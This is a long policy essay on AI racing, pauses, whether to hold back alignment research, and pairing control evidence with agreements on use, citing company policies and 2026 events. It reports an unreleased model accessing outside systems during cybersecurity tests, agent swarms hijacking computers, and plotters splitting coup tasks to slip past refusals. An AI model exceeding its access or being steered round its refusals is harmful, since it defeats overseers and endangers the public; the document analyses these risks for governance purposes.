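Katzke and Futerman argue that alignment does not remove all reason for restraint. A state may still hold back from building an AI it can control, because the attempt could start a war or destroy its own political system.

The constructed game can include these dangers. Suppose that a state racing alone has a 30% chance of provoking a ruinous war before it finishes. If it finishes, it has a 10% chance of losing control of the AI, and if it keeps control, there is a 25% chance that a small group uses the AI to take over the country. Racing alone is then worth about 4.7, less than the 5 from restraint, so trust is enough again even though researchers have almost solved alignment.

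A leader who expects to be in charge of the AI does not count the danger of a takeover, so racing alone is worth 6.3 to that leader. A democracy whose parliament and courts can stop a project has more reason to hold back than a dictatorship, so the less accountable state may be left to race.

Katzke and Futerman think a state racing to build superintelligence could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand superintelligence, did not know about the project, or believed they could win the race themselves. They find the first condition inconsistent with the case for racing and the second unlikely. The third would require a very close race, with no time to spare for safety. A rival could keep up by spying instead of going to war, but then the leader would not gain the advantage it was racing for.

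Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would attack. An attacker might not be able to destroy a rival's AI programme, and because both the United States and China have nuclear weapons, it is hard to imagine either risking a nuclear war over research that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues think a government might take that risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. If fear becomes strong only then, there will be little time to negotiate.

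Unlike fear of war or takeover, fear of defeat does not make racing alone less attractive. Suppose that being beaten leaves a state with −10 instead of 0. At d = 0.1, a race between two states now gives each −1 on average, so an agreement worth 5 to each is much more attractive than before. Yet racing alone still yields 9, because a state that wins does not suffer defeat. Both states would therefore value inspectors and penalties highly, but neither could rely on the other's good intentions.

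If states cannot get inspections, their fear of defeat drives them to race. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that officials who see defeat as unacceptable may tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control. The fear would be weaker if superintelligence could not overcome nuclear deterrence. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon has since argued that it could not, because countermeasures could protect a state's ability to strike back. The loser of a race would then remain safe from conquest and the winner would gain less. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a smaller advantage for the winner makes a joint pause easier to sustain.

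## Holding alignment research back, and why critics call it impractical

If fear of losing control of AI helps bring rivals to an agreement, it might seem that researchers should stop working to remove that fear. In the strong form of this idea, all alignment research waits until there are agreements on the use, spread and control of AI. In the weak form, the research continues, but people who could do it should usually choose other work, such as governance.

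Few writers, if any, argue for a complete halt to alignment research. Ball and Hackemann, like Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, warn that alignment methods can help people misuse AI, but neither pair calls for one. When readers took Nielsen to mean that nobody should align superintelligence, he denied it. He thinks a safe superintelligence would have to be aligned, but he also thinks people confuse controlling it with being safe from it.

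### The climber and the chalk

The published work that comes closest to arguing for the strong form is a philosophical puzzle. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so it is kinder to refuse and let her fall now, when she will break only a few bones.

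They apply the same reasoning to AI. Suppose an AI system is certain to cause a disaster, which they define as an event that kills 10,000 people or more. If safety measures postpone the disaster until the system is more powerful, and a more powerful system causes a worse disaster, then the measures do harm. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't grow more dangerous.

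Cappelen and his colleagues doubt the optimistic reply that safety may improve faster than the danger grows, because fallible people have to install the safeguards and because safety gets harder to improve as it approaches perfection. They compare improving safety to hitting an ever smaller part of a dartboard, whereas doing damage takes no precision. Even so, they present the argument as an example of "apparently sound reasoning that leads to a highly implausible conclusion".

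The argument depends heavily on failure being certain. If, to use invented numbers, a high fall does ten times as much harm as a low one, chalk is worth giving when it cuts the chance of a fall from 100% to below 10%. Alignment researchers hope to make failure less likely as well as later. The puzzle also gives no reason to wait for agreements. An agreement could keep the climber near the ground or put a net under her, and with a good enough net it would be safe to give her the chalk.

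### Leaving the work to others

Nielsen is the clearest advocate of the weak form, though he took some time to reach it. *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) describes an "alignment dilemma". Practical alignment work may be the only way to build safe systems, but it may also speed up an almost certainly bad outcome while only slightly improving the odds of a good one. He was "genuinely torn", partly because researchers learn fastest by testing their ideas on real systems.

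By 2025 he had concluded that, at the margin, it almost never makes sense to work on safety that the market already supplies, and he recommended work on governance, a pause or new institutions instead. He also believed that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic had made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he desperately hoped he was wrong.

Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment do we die anyway* is a milder example. Herd doubted whether he himself should keep helping with alignment, but he did not ask anyone else to stop.

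### Companies, careers and careless rivals

The first objection follows from Nielsen's own premise that companies need alignment to sell their products. If that is true, they will fund it even if other people choose to hold back. A law could force companies to stop, but a government that could police experiments inside them could probably also limit what they release, which would reduce misuse more directly. That leaves only people outside the companies, such as academics and charitable funders, who could move to other work. Nielsen can accept this because his advice is about where an extra person should go.

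But companies don't pay for all useful alignment work. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes developers who will give up only limited usefulness for safety. If they respond to outside pressure, they may choose whichever measures satisfy an assessor, a regulator or their own staff, even if other measures would reduce the risk more. A training method that makes AI more honest but slower might therefore attract as little money as governance does. Nielsen's rule would still allow work on such a method.

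Another objection is that researchers cannot easily change fields. An engineer who has spent ten years training neural networks has no particular talent for drafting treaties, and high pay at AI companies discourages leaving. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, replies that people worried about AI apply a double standard, because they attempt very difficult technical projects but dismiss slowing AI down as too ambitious. She also lists tasks that suit technical people, such as building demonstrations of the danger and working out what precautions laboratories should take in specific situations. Engineers can also build inspection tools, and students and funders can choose governance without abandoning an existing career.

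Critics also say that restraint by careful people gives careless people an advantage. Grace reports the worry that campaigns for slower AI would mostly slow the United States and discourage the friendliest companies, so that reckless ones finish first. This objection is especially serious for alignment research, because if nobody solves alignment, a developer who refuses to release an unaligned system has to wait while a careless one releases it anyway. Holding back the research could ensure that the first powerful system is unaligned and comes from a careless developer.

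The best reply is that a careless developer also needs a product that works, so poor alignment would slow it down as well. Competitors can also show restraint without a treaty. Grace points out that countries barely pursue genetically modifying humans, although it might make them more competitive, and that China imprisoned someone who had edited babies' genes. But a country that forgoes gene editing does not expect a rival to gain a decisive military advantage within a few years.

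### Slow treaties and fast development

Treaties usually take years, while AI companies release new models every few months. Intelsat's founders needed nine years to get from interim to permanent terms. OpenAI took less than two months to replace a model it had shelved. If alignment research had to wait for a treaty, several generations of AI might be released in the meantime.

Scientists can act faster than diplomats. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives the example of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, which is DNA combined from different organisms. Scientists voluntarily stopped the riskiest work, then met to assess the dangers and agreed on levels of containment. Decades of research followed without a documented public health incident. Asilomar is an encouraging precedent for a short halt followed by rules, but the scientists were not competing for a product worth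 trillions of dollars.

Grace also thinks economic pressure is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to develop penicillin as a drug until 1939, even though bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. However, her example shows that people can neglect a valuable technology for years, and AI already gets a lot of attention.

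Some of the delay comes from practical preparations. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), inspectors with current technology cannot check whether anyone is misusing AI chips until they know where the chips are. Governments could start locating chips now, before they agree on what to forbid. This is a good reason to start governance work early, but not a reason to delay alignment research.

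### Whether alignment research needs frontier models

Many people who want agreements first would also limit the development of more capable AI. Critics answer that such limits would slow alignment research too. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but sets out this argument, giving two reasons why alignment research might depend on frontier models, the most capable systems of their time. Researchers need powerful systems to study, because results from weaker ones may not carry over, and powerful systems could also do some of the research themselves.

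The field's history offers some support for the first reason. Before GPT-3 came out in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general AI to experiment on and worked mainly on theory and toy systems. Opponents of a pause expect a return to those conditions, where plausible but false ideas would survive because nobody could test them.

A pause would not necessarily hold alignment research back, because researchers could keep studying existing models for years. Regulators could also let researchers build somewhat more capable systems under strict controls. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that regulated development need not prevent research. But if results from weaker models don't carry over to more capable ones, researchers would eventually have to build dangerous systems to make progress.

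Grace mentions a related view, that safety research is most useful just before dangerous AI arrives. On this view, developers should get as close to the danger as they can, stop, and do the safety work there. The plan works only if developers recognise the right moment and all of them stop.

The second reason is the hope of automating alignment research. OpenAI planned to build a roughly human-level AI researcher to help align its successors, but it disbanded the responsible team in 2024. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* counters that early AGIs may be unable to solve alignment quickly and may not be aligned themselves. One of Herd's readers similarly argued that people need aligned AI before they can safely rely on AI for alignment research. Researchers could start with systems too weak to be dangerous and check their work, but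 checking gets harder as the systems become more capable than the researchers.

### Pauses that backfire

A pause in AI development could also go wrong by ending too soon or never ending. If it ends too soon, developers may rush. Manufacturers keep making chips and scientists keep having ideas while developers can't train larger systems, and developers can use all of these at once when the pause ends.

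Suppose nearly dangerous systems, the most informative ones to study, would arrive in year 4 and dangerous ones in year 7. Researchers would have three years to study the nearly dangerous systems. Now suppose governments impose a two-year pause in year 3, and developers catch up quickly afterward, so nearly dangerous systems arrive halfway through year 5 and dangerous ones halfway through year 7. The pause delays dangerous systems by only six months and shortens the time for studying the most informative systems from three years to two.

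Supporters of a pause reply that few of them want only a short halt. They want governments to start monitoring computing power immediately and to use a halt to set up permanent international rules, under which developers could build a powerful system once they had shown it was safe. Governments could also restrict chip production so that unused computing power doesn't build up. Opponents answer that they can't count on the international rules, because if only some countries joined, AI development might move to the others.

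The opposite fear is that a global ban would succeed and do harm. One opponent of a pause guessed that a successful ban would have a 30–40% chance of leading to permanent tyranny, because enforcing it would probably require a powerful world authority. The same person estimated only a 1–2% risk of catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment. On these estimates, even a successful pause would create a much larger risk than the one it was meant to prevent.

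Supporters point out that the world has largely contained nuclear weapons without a world government. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule, because aligned superintelligence could concentrate power in its developers' hands. A better comparison would weigh the tyranny a ban might bring against both the tyranny obedient AI might bring and the risk of losing control.

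Temporary bans can last a long time. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace uses the case to show that societies often hold back valuable technology out of caution. The case also shows that caution can do great harm.

A pause might gain a useful year or halve the number of dangerous projects. Grace suspects that people underrate such partial gains when they discuss slowing AI, treating a temporary delay as no delay at all and a rule that misses some dangerous projects as worthless.

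### If misaligned AI comes first

The most serious objection to the strong form is that AI may escape control before governments reach an agreement, which would make any later promises about its use worthless. This becomes more likely if alignment researchers stop work during the talks but developers don't.

Supporters of putting governance first can reply that limits on AI projects also reduce this danger, but only if the limits are already in place. Holding back alignment research while a race continues is much harder to defend.

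Another reply is that a small failure might frighten governments into acting. The evidence from 2026 is discouraging, because after the attack on Hugging Face, companies made only short pauses and signed a voluntary accord.

### A break-even calculation

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance of losing control of AI and, if people keep control, a 15% chance of a catastrophe from misuse. The chance of avoiding both is then 0.80 × 0.85, or 68%.

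Now suppose that having alignment researchers wait for agreements raises the risk of losing control to 24%. The chance of avoiding both catastrophes is then 0.76 × (1 − u), where u is the risk of misuse once the agreements are in place. This exceeds 68% only if u is below about 10.5%, so the agreements have to remove about 30% of the misuse risk to make up for the delay.

In general, if m is the risk of losing control without the delay, m′ the risk with it, and the misuse risk starts at u₀, the delay pays only if the later misuse risk is below

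1 − (1 − m)(1 − u₀)/(1 − m′).

The following table assumes that waiting always raises the risk of losing control by a fifth and that the misuse risk starts at 15%.

| Risk of losing control without the delay | Risk with the delay | Misuse risk below which the delay pays |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.4% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 12% | 13.1% |
| 20% | 24% | 10.5% |
| 40% | 48% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 60% | No agreement is enough |

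Someone who thinks alignment is easy can therefore justify a delay with modest agreements, but someone who thinks loss of control is about 50% likely cannot justify one at all. The table leaves out agreements that would reduce both risks and so make waiting more attractive.

In an earlier illustration, governments cut the misuse risk by four percentage points a year. At that rate, they would need about 13 months to get from 15% to 10.5%, and holding back alignment research would have to gain them that much extra time. Even Christiano's critic guessed that RLHF had brought powerful AI forward by only one or two months. To expect a 13-month gain, someone who accepts that guess would have to believe that future alignment methods will have a much larger effect.

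#### What evidence would set the numbers

Nobody can measure any of these risks directly. For loss of control, the most useful evidence would show how often AI systems deceive their operators or exceed their authority in realistic tests, and whether alignment methods keep working as the systems become more capable. For now, estimates rely mostly on judgement. The Redwood Research post predicts that companies will impose a 10–20% risk of an AI takeover each year at the dangerous stage. At 10% a year, the total risk passes 20% early in the third year. The critic of pauses put the total risk of technical failure at only 1–2%.

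Researchers can study misuse by looking at how much AI helps people planning attacks, how often officials stop attempted coups and how well past treaties held. This evidence is an imperfect guide because no past ruler had an obedient AI that could replace most officials and soldiers.

The case for the strong form depends most on how much holding back alignment research would delay powerful AI and how much of the lost research people could make up later. Researchers could learn something about the delay by recording how long companies postpone releases over alignment faults, and whether they release sooner once a fix is available.

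The calculation also treats each danger as happening only once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that people could face catastrophic risks from AI at several stages, including long after the first AGI. If the misuse risk returns every year, a lasting agreement and an alignment method that people can keep using are both worth more than the table suggests.

#### The choice for one person

A single researcher changes both risks only slightly. With the original figures of 20% for losing control and 15% for misuse, a year of governance work is as valuable as a year of alignment work if it lowers the misuse risk about 1.06 times as much as the alignment work lowers the risk of losing control. If the risk of losing control is 50%, the governance work has to lower the misuse risk 1.7 times as much.

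Nielsen's claim about the market changes this comparison. Suppose a company would replace four fifths of the alignment work a researcher gives up. With the original figures, the governance work then needs to achieve only about a fifth as much as before, so even someone who is fairly bad at governance might do more good there. If nobody would replace the work, the case for leaving alignment is much weaker.

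### Alignment first

Many people who favor solving alignment first think that even a good treaty would only delay the problem. Unless people give up powerful AI forever, somebody will eventually have to work out how to control it.

Herd later wrote, in reply to a reader, that pausing is hard and that developers have to get alignment mostly right before it is time to pause. He expects organisations and governments to manage only short pauses. An AI that follows instructions would make a short pause more useful, because its makers could question it about its alignment and correct it if something had gone wrong.

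He also hopes that aligned AI will help solve the governance problem. The first people to talk to a superhuman AGI may understand how dangerous it would be if everyone had one. They might then declare a worldwide moratorium, offer to share the benefits and use their AGI to enforce the ban with as little force as possible. Next, the AGI would help them work out how to give a superintelligence good values, and they would release it to act independently before anyone ruthless took control.

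This plan requires people with unprecedented power to give it away, yet Herd himself argues that the people who run AGI projects like power. They would benefit from leaving the governance problem unsolved, and an obedient AI would help them do so. One of his readers suggested telling a powerful AI to do the right thing, but someone in charge would have to want to give that order. Nielsen objects that the plan relies on the companies that are racing to build superintelligence. They would have to develop the institutions that will govern it while "remaining uncorrupted by the enormous power they'll wield". Herd asked for help judging how likely people are to act well once they have a real AGI.

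The case for doing alignment research first is more convincing if a single system or organisation is going to dominate the world, because the alignment of the one superintelligence that mattered would be enormously important. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes raised this scenario with Nielsen, who replied that alignment would still be only part of making the system safe, and that companies would pay for alignment research anyway. Nielsen suspects that alignment work has made such a takeover less likely, but that it would come sooner if it does happen.

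Supporters of doing alignment research first also have to explain why developers in a race would take the time to use the methods that researchers find. A developer may skip even a proven method if a rival is close behind.

### Problems that research may not solve in time

Even people who expect alignment to succeed may doubt that anyone will be ready for what comes next. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* lists eight further problems:

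- misuse
- malevolent rulers
- gradual loss of human influence
- permanent mass unemployment
- conflicts between AI systems that cause vast suffering
- the welfare of AI systems
- the welfare of animals
- serious moral mistakes

Its author thinks researchers will not solve these problems if AI transforms the world within a decade, since philosophers have made very little progress on some similar questions in 300 years.

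According to the essay, getting even one of the eight problems wrong could be catastrophic. If each had an independent 80% chance of being solved in time, the chance of solving all eight would be only 17%. This is a problem for both governance first and alignment first, because moving researchers from alignment to misuse research would at best deal with one of the eight.

One alternative is to build AI of roughly human ability, use it to solve the remaining problems and only then build more capable AI. The essay argues that this probably wouldn't work without a pause, because AI will probably be better at AI research than at philosophy, and developers would then reach superintelligence before anyone had settled the philosophical questions. One reader replied that human-level AI should be able to solve any problem that people can solve. Even if it can, people may ignore the answer, just as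 factory farming continues although most moral philosophers agree that it is wrong.

The essay favours a pause, with reservations. Problems other than alignment, such as the welfare of AI systems, strengthen the case for one because companies mostly ignore them, whereas they are at least working on alignment. But most people don't care much about these problems and might not use the extra time to solve them, and an aligned superintelligence might even do better. If developers build human-level AI before any pause, somebody still has to be able to stop them from going further, so the essay calls for people to start laying the groundwork for a pause today.

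## Pairing alignment research with rules and agreements

Anyone who plans a pause has to decide what would end it. A pause that ends as soon as developers can control their systems does nothing about misuse, and one that ends with only a treaty may leave good rules and a system that nobody can stop. Pairing makes the next step, such as a larger training run or a wider release, depend on both evidence that the developer can control the system and a commitment on its use, its spread or the power it brings.

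Developers who need both control methods and an agreement before deploying have to wait for whichever comes later. In the earlier example, control methods are ready in year five, powerful AI in year seven and an agreement in year eight, so these developers would deploy in year eight instead of year seven.

The second condition also gives impatient companies a reason to want an agreement. Suppose a developer loses $500 million for each month it can't release a controllable system. If the agreement is 12 months away, the developer would gain up to $6 billion by getting it signed today. But it would push for whatever agreement it could get fastest, and vague agreements are quicker to negotiate than strict ones. The condition therefore has to specify what the agreement must contain.

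If every major state has to sign an agreement before anyone may take a step such as training a larger model, a state that is behind can block the others by refusing. Requiring commitments only from those who want to take the step avoids this. A company that wants to train a larger model would then have to accept inspections and limits on how it uses that model, whatever its rivals do, though it would bear this burden alone.

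### What existing gates wait for

In 2023, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The third version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies on a roadmap for safety work and on risk reports, with provisions for outside review. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The race models would predict this change, since a company that enforces its own limits on development bears the full burden of keeping to them. Anthropic had revised the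 policy four more times by July.

OpenAI's gate of August 2026 was simpler and concerned whether the company could contain its own systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused its largest planned training run while it strengthened its safeguards, after an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company restarted the run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*.

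In September, Dario Amodei called on all AI companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and for outside evaluators to confirm that they had done so (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). His proposal would not halt training, but it would in effect make the whole industry's progress conditional on this work. He fears that AI is starting to build its own successors faster than people can learn to control them. He also worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

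Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were so weak that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and he believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. He adds that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", but he presents public debate as a benefit of the extra time, and his plan doesn't require any company to wait for the public to reach a decision.

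Amodei also supports restrictions on chip exports to China, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training one model on another's answers), according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He wants to keep China from overtaking the United States during a slowdown. One side imposes these limits on the other, so they could continue or end regardless of the pace of development.

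More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had made a more modest request in July, in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. According to a passage quoted by Reece (2026), society may need extra time to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads the letter as a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. The employees did not say what would have to happen before a slowdown could end.

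Two other proposals would stop development first. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and until there is strong public support. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time AI Safety Newsletter covered it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty from the same year, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have a coalition led by the United States and China cap the size of training runs and track AI chips. The halt would last until development could continue without catastrophic risks, including those from misuse and misaligned AI.

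The White House Accord, as worded in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, commits companies to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to fix any problems they find. It doesn't require them to stop under any circumstances, or to delay a release until an auditor is satisfied. The signatories wrote only that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

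The table compares these documents. "Partly" means that a document covers only some of the topic, or raises it without making any step depend on it. A company protecting its own models from theft does not count as a limit on spread, because any company would want to do that anyway.

| Document | Evidence of control | Limits on use | Limits on spread | Shared power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | Yes, unless rivals are too close | Partly (misuse by customers) | No | No |
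| OpenAI's pause of August 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Partly | No | No | No |
| Amodei's September essay | Yes | Partly (misuse by customers) | Partly (against China) | No |
| White House Accord | Partly (monitoring) | Partly (cyber, biological and chemical threats) | No | No |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Yes | No | Yes (nobody may build it) | Partly (public support) |
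| Draft international agreement | Yes | Partly (misuse is one reason for the halt) | Yes | No |

A gate that depends only on control opens once developers achieve control, so alignment research would shorten the delay by design, and the remaining dangers would not extend it. These are the second and third premises of the argument that alignment removes a reason for caution. The limits on use in the table mostly apply to customers, so a government or company that wanted to misuse its own system could pass most of these gates.

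#### Time without a condition

Amodei could reply that extra time helps even without a second condition. In the illustration above, if pacing delayed powerful AI from year seven to year nine, negotiators who finish in year eight would be in time. But under his plan, companies slow down to align and safeguard their models, so faster alignment progress would shorten the slowdown. If the slowdown lasted only six months, powerful AI would arrive six months before the agreement.

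Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing. He calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely. This condition also concerns safety. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice if that belief is wrong.

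OpenAI also wants legislation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asks Congress for mandatory national safety rules that depend on how capable a model is. Such a law could require the developer of any model above the capability threshold to show that it can control the model and also to file binding commitments about who may direct it. These commitments could, for instance, name the government bodies that would have access and the court that could review their use.

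Governments have already delayed AI for reasons other than alignment. Fortune reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with American export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials found that it had similar capabilities. These cases weaken the claim that only unsolved alignment slows developers. But the delays were short, and the government that imposed them accepted no limit on its own use of the models.

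### The exchange between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments began discussing some of these limits in the autumn of 2026. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, where the Chinese text uses "AI", so the talks are not confined to superintelligence in the usual sense.

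In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that work on the dialogue had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent's remarks in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions.

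This agreement between the two leading AI powers limits how AI is used, but it is weak so far. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included it. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only a more general remark by Xi about keeping AI under human control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that governments have to define which decisions must remain in human hands, or commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.

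The parts of this exchange do not depend on one another. The promise about military decisions is not conditional on progress in testing, and neither country has to slow down if the other breaks that promise. Limits on the spread of AI are also a source of conflict. Bessent said that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, though it allows some under licence. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, quoted by the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called Amodei's proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". An offer to share power might answer that complaint, but the announcements do not include one.

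A report by IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare ways to check compliance. The two governments could then pair the exchange with rules. For example, each might approve a larger training run only after the developer had passed agreed tests and its government had put the military limit in writing and accepted inspections. The governments could begin with the limit on the size of training runs, which are easier to inspect than military use.

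### Safety knowledge in return for joining

Alignment research could give countries a reason to sign an agreement. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), the political scientists Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager propose that countries leading in a dangerous technology share knowledge with countries that are behind, if those countries accept restrictions in return. The model is the nuclear bargain administered by the International Atomic Energy Agency, in which countries accept inspections in return for technology. With AI, the leaders could share methods for keeping systems under control, and the other countries could accept inspections and limits on use.

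A hypothetical example shows when a state would join the agreement. Suppose each generation of AI is worth 10 units to a state that uses it without limits and 6 to one that accepts limits. A state working alone has a 60% chance of losing control of its system, which then yields nothing. With the methods that members share, the chance is 10%. The state expects 10 × 0.4 = 4 units from each generation outside the agreement and 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 as a member, so it joins.

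The difficulty comes once the state has the methods, because it can then leave, ignore the limits and expect 10 × 0.9, or 9 units. States do leave such bargains, as North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The leaders could reduce this temptation by sharing methods that need regular updates. If each generation of AI needs new methods, a state that leaves gains 3.6 units in the current generation and loses 1.4 in every later one, so it does better to stay if it expects at least three more generations to matter. But if it believes that its current system would give it lasting dominance, it will leave anyway. The leaders could also keep the most sensitive methods on their own servers and let members use them there, so that a departing member takes less with it.

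The arrangement also needs the consent of everyone who holds the methods, currently several rival companies, universities and their governments. If one of them publishes, outsiders get the methods freely and have no reason to accept limits. Anthropic's strategy is to publish. In his November essay, Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which competitors adopt the safety methods that one company has made public. This should make AI systems safer everywhere, but the leaders can then no longer offer those methods in exchange for limits.

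Withholding safety methods also endangers the members who withhold them. Suppose the members would lose 8 units if an AI system escaped control in an outsider's laboratory. Their expected loss is 4.8 (0.6 × 8) if they withhold the methods and 0.8 (0.1 × 8) if they share them. An outsider that understands this can decline to join and wait for the members to share the methods for their own safety. The threat to withhold works best against states whose accidents would mostly harm themselves, but the harm from an accident with the most powerful systems is unlikely to stay within one state.

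Supporters of conditional sharing can answer this by dividing the knowledge in two. Leaders could give everyone the knowledge that mainly prevents accidents, such as warnings about incidents, tests for deception and ways to shut a system down. They could reserve for members the methods that also make AI more useful, such as ways of training it to follow complicated instructions reliably. The United States and China have started to do something close to the first kind of sharing, without conditions. The reserved methods would be a stronger incentive to join, but they would also strengthen each new member, which makes limits on use more important.

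### Refusals built into the AI

A developer can train an AI system to refuse certain uses no matter who asks. Under Anthropic's constitution (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, Claude should refuse to help any person or group seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether they are gaining power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check that power, and whether they are acting openly.

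Pairing is fairly simple here because developers use the same kind of training to make a model obey and to make it refuse. An assessor could test for both before a release. One tester might pose as a minister who wants material for blackmailing judges, and another as a company engineer who tells the model that its refusal is a mistake and orders it to continue. A model would pass if it handled ordinary instructions well but refused both testers.

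People who control the training can remove the rule, however. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to decline a task but not to sabotage its makers' attempts to correct or retrain it. This is sensible, because an AI that fought off retraining would itself be out of control. But a leader planning a coup could order engineers to train the refusal away. The rule would still slow the plot and force the leader to involve people who could object or warn others. Requiring a second body's consent would make the rule stronger.

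Plotters might not need to change the model if they could use a different one. Anthropic's constitution applies to its general models, but the company also has specialised models that do not fully fit it. Customers can switch to another supplier, as the Pentagon could when it fell out with Anthropic. To prevent this, every developer with a sufficiently capable model would have to adopt similar rules, and governments would have to agree to buy models that contain them. If even one capable model without the rule is available for download, anyone with enough computers can use it.

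Plotters can also hide a coup by dividing it into harmless-looking tasks. They might ask an AI for an army unit's duty roster in one conversation, a summary of officers' personnel files in another, and a plan for parade road closures in a third. The AI could refuse to help with a coup and still do all three. Someone would have to look across the conversations to see the pattern, and in a government system that would usually be the government itself.

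Some critics object more to the idea itself than to its loopholes. They argue that a company that writes rules about legitimate power gains influence over elected governments, and that its model might be wrong in an emergency. If plotters seized a capital and claimed to represent the constitution, a cautious AI might refuse to help the real government as well as the plotters. Supporters can answer that the rule would be a public decision if a legislature wrote it, as legislatures do for soldiers who receive unlawful orders. But a governing party with a large majority could then rewrite the rule, so the requirement for a second body's consent matters.

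Developers could also build AI systems that refuse to act alone. A weapons system could require a person's approval before a major strike, in line with the understanding reached in Shenzhen. But a commander could remove this safeguard without rivals noticing, so rivals would need inspectors with access to the systems.

### Evaluators who check use as well as safety

Outside evaluators could watch for problems that refusals don't address. Amodei wants each leading company to give a permanent team from an independent organisation the kind of access its employees have. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and of the process that produces them. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had started working with such evaluators.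 Fudenberg and Koh's work on hidden capabilities suggests that evaluators might also make pacing between companies easier.

To cover the second half of a pairing, the evaluators would also have to check how people use the systems. They would need to know which models are running, with what instructions, for which customers and for what purposes, including the company's own. Their report would then cover both conditions, and the company could take the next step only if it had met both.

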